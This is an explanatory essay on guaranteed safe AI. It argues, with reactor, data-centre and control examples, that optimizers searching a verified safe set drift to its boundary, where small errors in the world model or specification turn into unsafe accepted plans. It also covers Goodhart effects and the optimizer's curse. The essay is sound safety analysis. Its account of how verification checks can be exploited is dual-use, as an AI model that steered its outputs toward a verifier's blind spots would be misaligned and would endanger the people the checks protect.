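# Why Optimizers Drive Solutions to the Edge of a Verified Safe Set

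## The verified safe set and the optimizer that searches it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that give an AI system a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour, ideally a proof that it will meet a formal safety requirement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They objected that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour before a system's release but provides little evidence that there is none. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

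A safety proof adds assurance, but a system that has to pass one usually also has a job to do, such as balancing a power grid at low cost or sharing out time in a data centre. Its designers want it to do that job well, so it searches for the highest-scoring option the proof allows. That option often lies at the limit of what the proof allows, where a small mistake in the proof's assumptions is enough to make it unsafe. How often this happens depends on the shape of the problem, the kind of mistake, and how hard the system searches.

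### World model, specification and verifier

One of the three components of such a guarantee is the world model, a mathematical description of how each output of the AI system would affect the world. It needs only enough detail to express the safety requirement. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller, but they may not be able to for something like an economy, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning would then have to supply the model. A world model can also allow for more than one possibility. For example, it can include a whole class of actions a person might take instead of predicting one, and a plan then has to be safe for every action in that class.

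The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. Without a world model, a specification can only constrain a program's inputs and outputs, but harm comes from the later effects of those outputs on the world. Control engineers routinely prove that a robot will avoid collisions or that a drone will stay inside a safe region, but other specifications are very hard to write. For example, it is far from clear how to state formally that a chatbot must never give harmful advice.

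The verifier certifies that an output meets the specification relative to the world model. Formally, the specification assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in some permissible set. For example, φ might be the probability that a plant runs for a year without an explosion, and the permissible set might be all values of 0.9999 and above. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and they think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. At level 9, the probability of failure is no greater than the verifier's figure for it. A formal proof of safety is the special case where that figure is zero, though only within the world model.

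Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this kind of work since 2024. In 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in funding and focuses on tools for modelling and proof and on cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million. ARIA first planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would check whatever an AI agent proposed to do. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that fast AI progress and poorer prospects of an international consensus led ARIA to turn away from that plan and move £18 million from training AI systems into the tools.

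### What a certificate asserts

A verifier's evidence often takes the form of a certificate. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, defines a certificate as extra information that an algorithm supplies with its answer so that a second, much simpler algorithm can check that the answer is correct. A powerful AI system can then do the hard work of finding the proof, while people only have to trust the checker, which is small enough to verify by hand.

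These certificates typically support statements of the form "if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability of B at time t₁ lies within a certain range." For a chemical plant, the statement might be that if the cooling system works at the start of a shift, the probability of an explosion by the end of the shift is below one in a million.

This claim depends on more than the condition after "if". The cooling system has to work at the start of the shift, but the world model also has to predict the plant's behavior correctly, and the specification has to capture what people meant by "safe". For example, a plant that never explodes can still poison a river. A correct proof shows that the conclusion follows from these premises, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions",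 which people have to audit carefully.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety argument rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. They also allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, they argue that one should believe the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand and n at one thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

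The bound is sound, but ε has to hold for the policy that actually runs, and a search selected that policy. If the search tends to favour policies whose safety the world model overestimates, an error rate measured on ordinary policies will be too low for the selected one. The formula does not correct for how the policy was found. The definition of guaranteed safe AI deliberately leaves this open, because Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to hold however the AI system was produced. The guarantee does hold relative to the world model, where a certificate is equally valid for a plan picked at random and for the best of a billion candidates. But the two plans may not be equally likely to be safe in the world.

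### Two sets and the search between them

Call the set of all options that the verifier accepts V, the verified safe set. An option here may be a plan, a design, a setting or a whole policy. Let f(x) be the objective, the performance score of option x. The system's task is then to

maximize f(x) over x in V.

Papers on guaranteed safe AI seldom state the problem in this form, but many of the cases they describe fit it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a data centre where an AI model has to find the optimal allocation of computing resources within economic, legal and security constraints. Dalrymple wanted to train controllers that carried safety guarantees, performed well in typical situations and outperformed uncertified controllers. He mentions training methods that remove any action the verifier would reject, so that the controller learns to choose only among permitted actions.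 He also describes an AI system that would submit its outputs to a proof checker and revise them until they passed, which is itself a way of searching V. ARIA stopped the machine-learning work while it was still selecting a team for the main phase, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025), so none of this provides evidence about how such controllers behave at their limits.

Let S be the truly safe set, meaning every option that is safe by the standard the specification's writers had in mind. Nobody can list S. If anyone could, they would use it in place of V. A false acceptance is an unsafe option that the verifier passes, so it is in V but not in S. A false rejection is a safe option that the verifier rejects, so it is in S but not in V. A false rejection reduces performance somewhat, while a false acceptance may do much more harm, but only if the system picks it.

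The usual response to this imbalance is to tolerate many false rejections to keep false acceptances few. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. For example, a developer might require that the AI system have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world, which would exclude many harmless actions along with the harmful ones. Their definition also requires the world model to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. If these precautions worked completely, every member of V would also be a member of S, and the optimizer could safely go to the edge of V. The problem arises only if V contains some false acceptances and the objective favours them.

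### Pass or fail

The specification may produce a number between 0 and 1, but the permissible set turns it into a yes or a no. This is useful because a regulator can publish a threshold, the public can argue about it, and an outsider can check whether a given system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues think societies should ideally settle such thresholds by collective deliberation. It is much easier to deliberate over a limit than over a formula that trades safety against profit.

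Slack is the distance between an option and the limit that a constraint sets. The drawback of a pass/fail test is that a plan with a lot of slack and a plan with none both belong to V, so in the problem as written, only the objective decides between them. If performance improves as slack shrinks, the optimizer will use up the slack, even for a very small improvement.

Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications that reward the system without limit for some feature of the world. They argue that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which would relieve the optimization pressure. This is sensible, because a system rewarded for every extra unit of measured "safety" has a reason to push the measurement to absurd lengths, whereas one that only has to meet a requirement can meet it and stop. But the remedy only deals with the pressure to maximize the specification itself.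 In the problem above, the system also maximizes a separate performance objective, and the specification restricts which options it can choose. Once an option is inside V, moving further from the boundary does nothing more to satisfy the specification, and moving closer to it may well improve performance.

They also warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable under strong optimization, and they connect this with Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The warning doesn't specify how accurate the specification must be, or whether it must be equally accurate everywhere in V.

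### A reactor

A small example makes the difficulty easier to examine. A planner sets the temperature t of a chemical reactor, in degrees Celsius, and wants the highest yield. The yield, in per cent, is

y(t) = 60 + 0.8(t − 100) − 0.005(t − 100)².

The yield is 60 at 100 °C. It rises to 74 at 120 °C, 84 at 140 °C and 87.5 at 150 °C, reaches its peak of 92 at 180 °C, and then falls.

Above a certain temperature, the reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and the reactor goes into thermal runaway. The specification forbids this. According to the world model, the critical temperature is 150 °C, so the verifier accepts every t up to and including 150, and those temperatures make up V. The planner picks 150. The verifier would also have accepted 120 °C, which leaves a margin of 30 degrees, but the yield would have been 13.5 points lower.

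The true runaway temperature is 150 + e. The error e is fixed for this reactor, but the engineers do not know it. They describe their uncertainty by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so they think there is about a two-in-three chance that the model is within five degrees of the truth. The truly safe set S consists of the temperatures below 150 + e. If e is −4, the reactor runs away at 146 °C, and every temperature from 146 to 150 is a false acceptance. If e is +4, the temperatures above 150 and below 154 are false rejections, and the plant loses a little yield without becoming safer.

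The model in this example is right on average, so optimistic bias doesn't exaggerate the problem. However, the engineers set the verified limit at their best estimate and left no margin for error. The example is also much simpler than a real planning problem. It has one variable, one constraint, an exact formula for the yield, and an error with a known distribution. Real plans may have thousands of variables, and the error may lie in something the model omits.

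### The argument in four claims

The worry about optimizers and verified safe sets is really an argument with several steps, and each of them could fail.

1. The best permitted plan tends to lie at the boundary of V, where an arbitrarily small change can lead outside it. In the reactor this is true because the yield is still rising at 150 °C. Had the yield peaked at 130 °C, the planner would have stopped there and left twenty degrees of slack, without anybody asking it to.
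2. Errors in the world model or the specification matter most at the boundary. If the model puts the runaway temperature three degrees too high, a reactor at 150 °C is in danger and one at 120 °C is not.
3. Forbidding one bad plan yields a similar one. If the operator reacts to an accident by banning the setting of 150 °C and nothing else, the planner will choose 149.9 °C. With a single temperature the better repair is obvious, since one can lower the limit. With a plan of a thousand steps it may be hard to see what there is to lower.
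4. Real planners search hard enough for this to matter. An exact maximizer goes to 150 °C. A planner that tries ten random temperatures between 100 and 150 °C and keeps the best of them will end up, on average, at about 145 °C. One that has learned to imitate cautious human operators may never go near the limit at all.

Neither the claim about the boundary nor the claim about errors is enough to show a danger by itself. A plan at the boundary of a set that contains no false acceptances is safe, and a set full of false acceptances does little harm if the objective leads the optimizer away from them. The claim about bans concerns what happens after someone notices a failure, so it bears mostly on whether trial and error can repair a faulty specification. All three claims are largely mathematical, and they could hold for an ideal maximizer that nobody will ever build. Whether real planners search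 hard enough for the claims to apply to them is an empirical question about trained systems, and the answer may change as those systems improve.

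## When the best permitted solution lies on the boundary

The reactor planner stops at 150 °C because the yield is still rising there. The same reasoning applies to any smooth objective. Suppose the best option in V has slack against every limit. The planner could then make a small change in any direction and stay inside V. None of these changes improves the score, so the objective must be flat at that point. If the objective is not flat anywhere inside V, the best option must therefore lie on the boundary.

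An objective is concave if its graph curves downward everywhere, as the reactor's yield does. A flat point on such a graph is the highest point overall, inside V or outside it. An engineer can therefore find the best option without the specification and submit it to the verifier. If the verifier accepts it, the specification does not lower the best achievable score. If the verifier rejects it and no other option scores as well, the best permitted option is on the boundary. The reactor's best temperature without a limit is 180 °C, which the verifier rejects, so its best permitted temperature is at the limit.

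An objective with several peaks can be an exception. Its highest peak may lie outside V while a lower peak inside V still scores higher than every point on the boundary. The specification then changes the optimizer's solution, but the new solution still has slack.

### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

When a planner faces many limits, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions identify which ones keep it from a better solution and how much the solution would improve if each were loosened slightly. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published the conditions in 1951, but William Karush had already stated them in his unpublished 1939 master's thesis.

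Suppose V consists of all options x that satisfy the inequalities g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0. The reactor has one such inequality, with g(t) = t − 150. Each limit gets a number λᵢ, its multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state the conditions for minimizing a cost. For maximizing f under inequality limits, they become:

1. The option respects every limit: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0.
2. No multiplier is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0.
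3. For each limit, either the slack or the multiplier is zero: λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0.
4. The slopes balance: ∇f(x) = λ₁∇g₁(x) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x).

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction where f rises fastest and is longer where f is steeper. Condition 4 means that any small step that raises the score at a steady rate breaks at least one active constraint, meaning a limit with no slack left.

In the reactor, the yield has slope 0.8 − 0.01(t − 100) and g has slope 1, so condition 4 gives λ = 0.8 − 0.01(t − 100). If there were slack, condition 3 would make λ zero and t would be 180 °C, which is above the 150 °C limit. So there is no slack, t is 150 °C and λ is 0.3 points of yield per degree. If the limit were 190 °C instead, the planner could choose 180 °C, with a multiplier of zero and ten degrees of slack. At 190 °C the yield would already be falling, so λ would be −0.1, which condition 2 rules out.

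Condition 3 is called complementary slackness. To see why it holds, suppose the planner may exceed the limits, but its score falls by λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit of excess over limit i and rises by λᵢ for each unit of slack. The adjusted score is then f(x) − λ₁g₁(x) − … − λₘgₘ(x). This adjustment never lowers the score of an option that respects the limits, so the best adjusted score is at least f(x\*), the score of the best permitted option x\*. In well-behaved problems, some choice of λ₁, …, λₘ makes the two equal, a property called strong duality. With those values, x\* can't gain anything from its slack, because the best adjusted score would then exceed f(x\*). Any limit with slack at x\* must therefore have λᵢ = 0.

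For the reactor, the right penalty is 0.3 per degree. With this penalty and no temperature limit, a planner would choose exactly 150 °C. With a penalty of 0.2, it would choose 160 °C.

Strong duality usually holds for convex problems, which here means f is concave and every gᵢ is convex. Slater's condition guarantees it for these problems, and requires only that some option satisfy every limit with room to spare, as 120 °C does in the reactor. A plan then meets the KKT conditions exactly when it is optimal. Without convexity, a plan can meet all four conditions and still be far from the best, because they only concern slopes at the plan itself. The verified safe set of a complicated plan is probably not convex, so in practice the conditions describe where a search may stop rather than the best plan overall.

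### The reward for crossing a limit

Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable score improves as a limit is loosened, provided the score changes smoothly with the limit. Raising the reactor's limit from 150 to 151 °C lifts the best yield from 87.5 to about 87.8. If strong duality holds, the multiplier also bounds the effect of larger changes. Raising the limit by thirty degrees can add at most 9 points, and it actually adds 4.5 because the yield flattens near its peak. Lowering the limit by ten degrees must reduce the yield by at least 3 points, and it reduces it by 3.5.

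The multiplier therefore measures how much the planner would gain by crossing the limit. The planner can't get this gain if the verifier is right about where danger begins. But if the verifier sets the limit one degree too high, the planner gains about 0.3 points from the mistake. Many solvers report the multipliers along with the solution, so an auditor with thousands of limits can see which ones the planner would gain most by crossing. Those limits deserve to be checked first, though the auditor has to allow for different units, because a gain per degree and a gain per bar of pressure are not directly comparable.

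An exact maximizer goes to the edge even when the reward is small. With a limit of 179 °C, the multiplier would be only 0.01, but the planner would still choose 179 °C. Staying ten degrees below that limit would reduce the yield by 0.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for a limit of 150 °C. If the limit were exactly 180 °C, the planner would have no slack but would gain nothing by crossing it, because the yield peaks at that temperature.

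### Objectives that lead to the boundary

A linear objective gives the clearest example of a best solution on the boundary. Suppose a data centre can sell 100 machine-hours to two customers, where the first pays 3 per hour and the second pays 2. A security rule allows the first customer at most 60 hours. The best allocation gives 60 hours to the first customer and 40 to the second, for an income of 260. This allocation reaches both limits. Raising the total by one hour would add 2 to the income, and raising the first customer's limit by one hour would add 1, because an hour now sold for 2 could be sold for 3.

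The permitted allocations form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a cube. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, or vertices. A linear objective gives that point the same weighted average of the vertices' scores, so at least one vertex must score as well as the point does. There is therefore always an optimal vertex. In n dimensions at least n limits meet at each vertex, so an allocation among fifty customers can have fifty active constraints at once. Many of these may be trivial, such as the rule that nobody can receive a negative number of hours. (The policies of a finite decision process also form a polytope if one describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state.)

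Something similar happens over time in bang-bang control, where the best controller always uses one extreme setting or the other. Suppose a motor has to move a platform one metre, from rest to rest, as fast as possible, and the safety limit on acceleration is 4 metres per second squared in either direction. The fastest plan accelerates at the full 4 for half a second, then brakes at the full 4 for half a second. It is at the safety limit at every moment except the instant when it switches. This pattern is common when the control has a linear effect on both the system and the score, because the best setting at each moment is then an extreme one unless the effect happens to be zero.

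The objective doesn't have to be linear, though. If it has no flat point inside V, the best solution in V lies on the boundary. Weight, speed and cost are often objectives of this kind, since designers can usually keep improving them until another constraint stops them.

### Objectives that stop short of it

The best solution most simply stays clear of the limits when the objective peaks inside the set, and a penalty that rises with intensity can create such a peak. Suppose the platform's operator allows two seconds for the same move and wants to minimize total squared acceleration, a rough measure of the heat the motor generates. The best plan then starts at 1.5 metres per second squared and changes smoothly to braking at 1.5. The limit of 4 would bind only if the move had to take less than about 1.2 seconds.

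The same thing can happen in the reactor. If heating costs 0.005(t − 100)² in the same units as the yield, the best temperature falls to 140 °C, which leaves ten degrees of slack. But this slack depends on prices. If the product's value doubles and the heating cost stays the same, the best temperature without a limit rises to 153 °C, so the planner returns to the 150 °C limit. The safety margin disappears even though the specification and the world model haven't changed. A designer can also create slack deliberately by adding a penalty near the limit, as log barriers do.

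An objective can also be satiable, which means that beyond some level more performance adds nothing. If the operator needs a yield of only 80 per cent, every temperature from about 131 to 150 °C is equally good, so the planner has no reason to prefer the 150 °C limit but could still pick it. With a second rule, such as choosing the coolest of these temperatures, it would pick 131. If the operator asks for 90 per cent, which no permitted temperature achieves, a planner that gets as close as it can will choose 150.

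### Where the best engineering designs lie

Some of the best evidence on how common these cases are in practice comes from mechanical design. In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) checked nine engineering problems, including a pressure vessel, a welded beam and a gas pipeline. In all nine, the best design was on the boundary between designs that work and designs that fail.

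An aircraft wing, for example, should be as light as possible. A designer keeps removing material until the wing begins to break, so the best design is the one just before that point. Similarly, a motor runs faster as the voltage rises, until it overheats.

The designs were on the boundary of only a few constraints. The speed reducer, a type of gearbox, had eleven constraints, two of which were active at the optimum. A cantilever beam with thirty variables had twenty-one constraints, only one of which was active. Over all nine problems, 14 of 66 constraints were active. The other 52 had slack, so small errors in them would probably not have made the best designs unsafe.

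Nine out of nine is a strong result, but these are benchmark problems, and most of them minimize weight, volume or cost. Such objectives have no natural minimum inside the set. Where the best design was unknown, Tian and colleagues approximated it with millions of trial evaluations. They also changed the objective in three artificial problems while keeping the constraints the same, which showed how much the objective matters. In one of these problems, minimizing x₁ + x₂ put the best point on the boundary, and changing the objective to (x₁ − 0.4)² + (x₂ − 0.45)² moved it inside the set.

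Tian and colleagues limit their claim to physical constraints and accept that the best design may lie well inside a limit that users impose. People impose verified limits, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to them, but it does when the verified limit is a cautious version of a physical one. If a wing keeps getting better as it gets lighter, until it breaks, then the optimizer will keep making it lighter until it reaches a stress limit set at half the breaking load. A rule with no bearing on performance, such as a ban on lead paint, would hardly affect the wing's weight, so its multiplier would be close to zero.

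Some evidence also suggests that searching near the edge helps. Tian and colleagues built a search method that learns from earlier trials which designs are likely to work. It may test a design that it rates as more likely to fail than to work if its estimate is uncertain enough. A variant that only tested designs with at least an even chance of working did about as well on small problems but fell behind on problems with many variables. The only penalty for a failed trial in this comparison was the wasted trial, which would not be true in a chemical plant. Still, developers who want high performance have a reason to build optimizers that concentrate their search near the boundary.

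### Many dimensions

Most of a high-dimensional set lies close to its boundary, so even a randomly chosen point tends to land near it. In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the points more than 0.05 from every face form a smaller cube with sides of length 0.9 and volume 0.9ᵈ. The remaining 1 − 0.9ᵈ of the volume lies within 0.05 of a face. This share is 10 per cent on a line, 19 per cent in a square, 65 per cent in ten dimensions and 99.5 per cent in fifty.

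This weakens the contrast between optimized and ordinary plans. In the reactor, a random temperature usually has plenty of slack, but a random plan with fifty variables almost certainly has little slack somewhere, so small errors are a concern for it too.

The optimizer's solution is still closer to the boundary than a random point is. A random point in the fifty-dimensional cube is within 0.05 of about five of the hundred faces on average, and its distance from the nearest one is typically about 1 per cent of the side. The best vertex for a linear objective touches fifty faces. It also matters which faces are dangerous. Suppose only one of the hundred is a safety limit, and the others are harmless limits such as the maximum opening of a valve. A random point has a 5 per cent chance of being within 0.05 of the dangerous face, however many dimensions there are. If crossing that face would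 raise a linear score, the optimizer always chooses a point on it.

The more variables a problem has, the less likely an optimizer is to find a peak with slack against every limit. Suppose fifty variables contribute to the score independently, each with its own peak and limits. If each peak has a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond a limit, the chance that at least one limit binds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. Real variables are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that at least one limit will usually bind in a large problem, even if most have plenty of slack.

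### Plans and programs

An AI system's output is often a list of steps or a piece of code, which cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. The boundary then consists of the accepted outputs that are neighbours of a rejected one, under some chosen definition of neighbour. For example, two plans could count as neighbours if they differ in a single step, and two programs if they differ in a single character.

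Under definitions like these, nearly every solution may be on the boundary. A plan of 1,000 steps with ten possible actions at each step has 9,000 neighbours. If the verifier independently rejected each neighbour with a probability of one in a thousand, it would have about a one in 8,000 chance of accepting them all. A program's neighbours are even more likely to be rejected, because changing one character often stops a program from running. A verified program can therefore have a rejected neighbour without being close to doing harm.

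Slack is usually more informative when measured in a quantity that the specification limits, such as a temperature or a probability of failure. If the specification allows a failure probability of one in ten thousand and risk improves performance, the optimizer will use as much of that allowance as it can, which may not be all of it. Suppose the reactor's control has settings only at 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 °C. The planner chooses 140, which has ten degrees of slack even though the next setting, 160, is rejected. Raising the limit by nine degrees would gain nothing, but raising it by ten would add 6 points of yield. A discrete problem may have no steady rate of gain for a multiplier to measure, and the remaining slack depends on how coarse the choices are.

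Some specifications don't limit a quantity. For example, a specification might forbid a program from writing to another program's memory. An optimizer can still use up slack by removing redundant protection. Suppose it searches for the fastest program that a verifier can prove safe. Run-time checks slow a program down, so the optimizer will remove every check that the proof makes unnecessary. The result is just as safe relative to the world model, but no redundant checks are left to catch a problem if the world model is wrong about the hardware.

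### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be fully satisfied, and an upper bound on the degree of satisfaction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a reactor controller must maximize the probability of avoiding an explosion. That probability can't exceed 1, but if each further degree of cooling makes an explosion slightly less likely, the controller will keep cooling for smaller and smaller gains. A pass/fail threshold, such as a probability of 0.9999, removes the incentive to cool further once the threshold is met.

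Relaxing the limit would still improve performance, and the multiplier measures the rate of improvement. At 150 °C the reactor fully satisfies its specification, but the multiplier is 0.3 because it comes from the slope of the yield, which doesn't depend on the form of the specification.

Relieving that pressure would also require a satiable objective. In Dalrymple and colleagues' data-centre example, the specification itself includes efficient allocation according to business agreements. An operator could turn this goal into a list of targets, such as a guaranteed number of machine-hours for each customer, and the system would have nothing left to maximize once it had met them all.

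Developers may be reluctant to settle for a list of fixed targets. ARIA (2024) hoped that its programme would lead to AI systems that improve the performance of critical infrastructure, and noted that even small improvements in the energy sector could save huge amounts of money. A grid operator who settled for a fixed target would lose any savings beyond it, and those savings are much of the reason to use an AI system.

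## Why errors in the model and the specification matter most at the boundary

The reactor's engineers can't be sure that the verified limit of 150 °C is correct. A setting with s degrees of slack is unsafe if the true runaway temperature is at least s degrees below the model's. The engineers put the standard deviation of the model's error at 5 degrees, so the probability of this is Φ(−s/5), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z.

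| Setting | Slack | Yield | Chance that it is unsafe | Same chance if the model's limit is 3 degrees too high on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 0 | 87.5 | 50% | 73% |
| 145 °C | 5 | 85.9 | 16% | 34% |
| 140 °C | 10 | 84.0 | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| 135 °C | 15 | 81.9 | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 130 °C | 20 | 79.5 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The planner's choice of 150 °C has a 50% chance of being unsafe. Moving to 145 °C lowers yield by 1.6 points and the risk by 34 percentage points. Moving from 145 °C to 140 °C lowers yield by another 1.9 points but the risk by only 14 percentage points. Going below 140 °C can reduce the risk only slightly, because little remains.

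The last column shows the risk when the model's limit is also 3 degrees too high on average. This error raises the risk by 23 percentage points at 150 °C but by less than one point at 135 °C. The proportional increase is larger at 135 °C, about sixfold, but the risk there starts from a very low level.

These figures depend on the normal distribution, which makes large errors very rare. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a way to train AI agents under a safety limit, warns that normal tails underestimate risk. Its method instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. For the reactor, the inequality guarantees only that the risk at 140 °C is at most 20 per cent, and lowering that bound to 2.3 per cent would take about 33 degrees of slack. Because the inequality is so cautious, agents that had to keep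 the chance of a violation below 2 per cent typically ended well below that limit and gave up some reward.

### What the proof needs

The verifier's proof is as valid for 150 °C as for 120 °C, however many settings the planner compares. But 150 °C is the model's limit, so it is unsafe if that limit is even slightly too high, while 120 °C stays safe even if the limit is almost thirty degrees too high.

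*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026), which deals with optimization under learned constraints, provides useful terms for the general case. Let h(x) be the true constraint, where x is safe if h(x) ≤ 0, and let ĥ(x) be the model's estimate of it. The error h(x) − ĥ(x) is optimistic when positive, because the model then underestimates the hazard, and pessimistic when negative. A false acceptance is an unsafe option that the model estimates to be safe, so that ĥ(x) ≤ 0 < h(x).

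Since the slack according to the model is −ĥ(x), a false acceptance occurs exactly when the optimistic error exceeds the slack. When the slack is zero, any optimistic error causes a false acceptance.

The same reasoning applies when a specification puts a limit in the wrong place. If a rule allows 10 units of a pollutant but harm begins at 9, a plan that emits 5 units is still safe, while a plan that emits 10 is not.

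### Three different edges

A plan "at the edge" may be at the limit a constraint sets, at the extreme of the available options, or at the limit of the conditions in which anyone has checked the model. These edges can coincide. If the verified limit is 150 °C, the reactor's heater can go no higher, and the operators have never run it hotter, then a plan to run at 150 °C is at all three.

Now suppose the heater reaches 250 °C and the engineers have run small test reactors up to 200 °C, deliberately setting off runaways. The planner still chooses 150 °C, with no slack, but this setting is in the middle of the heater's range and well inside the tested range. The tests might reduce the standard deviation of the error from 5 degrees to 0.5. Even so, the chance that 150 °C is unsafe is still 50 per cent, because the model is as likely to overestimate the safe limit as to underestimate it. But the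 tests reduce the slack needed for safety, and one degree is now enough to lower the risk to 2.3 per cent.

If the heater reaches only 130 °C, the planner chooses 130 °C. This is the most extreme setting available, but it leaves twenty degrees of slack.

A plan can also fall outside the tested conditions without approaching any limit. Suppose the verifier allows up to 150 °C and 10 bar, and engineers have tested the reactor at 100 °C and 2 bar, 140 °C and 2 bar, and 100 °C and 8 bar. A plan with 135 °C and 7 bar is well below both limits, and each value is within the tested range. But nobody has tested high temperature and high pressure together, and the certificate doesn't show this unless the specification includes it.

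Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) argue in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* that a model's predictions at optimized solutions can be trusted only if the optimizer is restricted to solutions that resemble the model's training data. The usual remedy is a trust region, an extra constraint that keeps the search near the data. One choice is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. It would exclude the plan at 135 °C and 7 bar.

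Limiting solutions to the convex hull of the data can be too strict, because models with many inputs often predict accurately outside it. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) therefore also allows solutions within a set distance of a data point. A larger distance permits better solutions but makes the learned constraints less reliable.

*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) keeps the search inside a trust region near the data. If no option in that region satisfies the learned constraint, the method lets the search violate the constraint, at a penalty, but still keeps it inside the region. This makes sense during a search because the learned constraint is only a prediction and is more reliable near the data. But allowing the violation would not make a hazardous plan acceptable to carry out.

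Optimization tends to push a system both outside the range covered by data and up to the limit of the verified safe set. Most data come from ordinary operation. If operators have always run a reactor between 100 and 120 °C, a planner has to leave that range to get a higher yield. It then continues to the verified limit, where there is no margin for error and the model may also be least accurate.

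False acceptances can also lie deep inside V. In some reactors, a low temperature is dangerous because unreacted material builds up and may later react all at once. If the model leaves this out, 103 °C could be a false acceptance with 47 degrees of slack. A planner that maximizes yield would avoid it, but one that minimizes heating costs might choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a real case of the same kind, in which attackers broke into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Errors therefore matter most at the boundary when a limit is slightly misplaced, but when the model omits a hazard, the danger depends on which solutions the objective favors.

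### Goodhart effects on a constraint

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. Two of these, the regressional and extremal effects, need only an imperfect proxy and some selection. (The causal and adversarial effects involve interventions that change the system, or other agents with their own goals.)

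Their basic model already resembles a pass/fail test. A regulator can't observe the goal G, so it permits every state whose proxy M reaches a threshold c. For a verifier, G is the plan's true slack, M is the plan's predicted slack, and c is zero.

In the regressional effect, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting for a high M then selects partly for the noise, so G tends to be lower than M suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

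For a constraint, the size of the effect depends on where the plans come from. Suppose a planner generates many plans, each with its own prediction error, and these errors have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The plans' true slack has a mean of −10 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, so most are unsafe. A plan with a predicted slack of exactly zero then has a true slack of −2 degrees on average and a 67 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the mean true slack is +10 degrees instead, a plan with the same prediction has a 33 per cent chance of being unsafe. A plan that only just passes is therefore more likely to be unsafe if it comes from a search that produces mostly unsafe plans.

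In the original reactor, the error e is the same for every temperature setting, so comparing settings can't select for a favourable error. The reactor therefore has no regressional effect among its temperatures, and its risk comes entirely from the lack of slack.

In the extremal effect, selection moves the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the model was too simple. Suppose the heat from a reaction doubles every 20 degrees, from 2 units at 100 °C to 4 units at 120 °C. Engineers test only this range and fit a straight line through the two end points. Within the range, the line overestimates the heat by at most about 6 per cent, which is an error on the cautious side. If the cooling system can remove 7 units, the line predicts runaway at 150 °C. The heat actually reaches 7 units at about 136 °C, so even a setting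 of 140 °C, ten degrees below the predicted limit, is a false acceptance.

The relationship between a measurement and the quantity it measures can also change beyond some point. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Suppose a crane must stop when the measured wind speed reaches 22 metres per second, but its instrument is accurate only up to 20 and reads 21 when the true speed is 25. An operator who always stops at 15 would never discover the fault, but an optimizer that keeps the crane working for as long as the rule allows would run it in winds well over the limit.

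*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the difference between the two effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It considers the extremal effect harder to anticipate because a proxy may work well under weak optimization and then fail suddenly as optimization gets stronger.

The extremal effect works a little differently on a constraint than on a reward. An optimizer pushes a reward as high as it can, so it tends toward extreme values of the proxy. Pushing a safety measure past its limit gains nothing, because the verifier would reject the plan. The limit is an unusual value only if people normally operate far from it. The plan may still be extreme in other ways, because the optimizer keeps pushing the objective.

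### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, or 1.54 with ten options.

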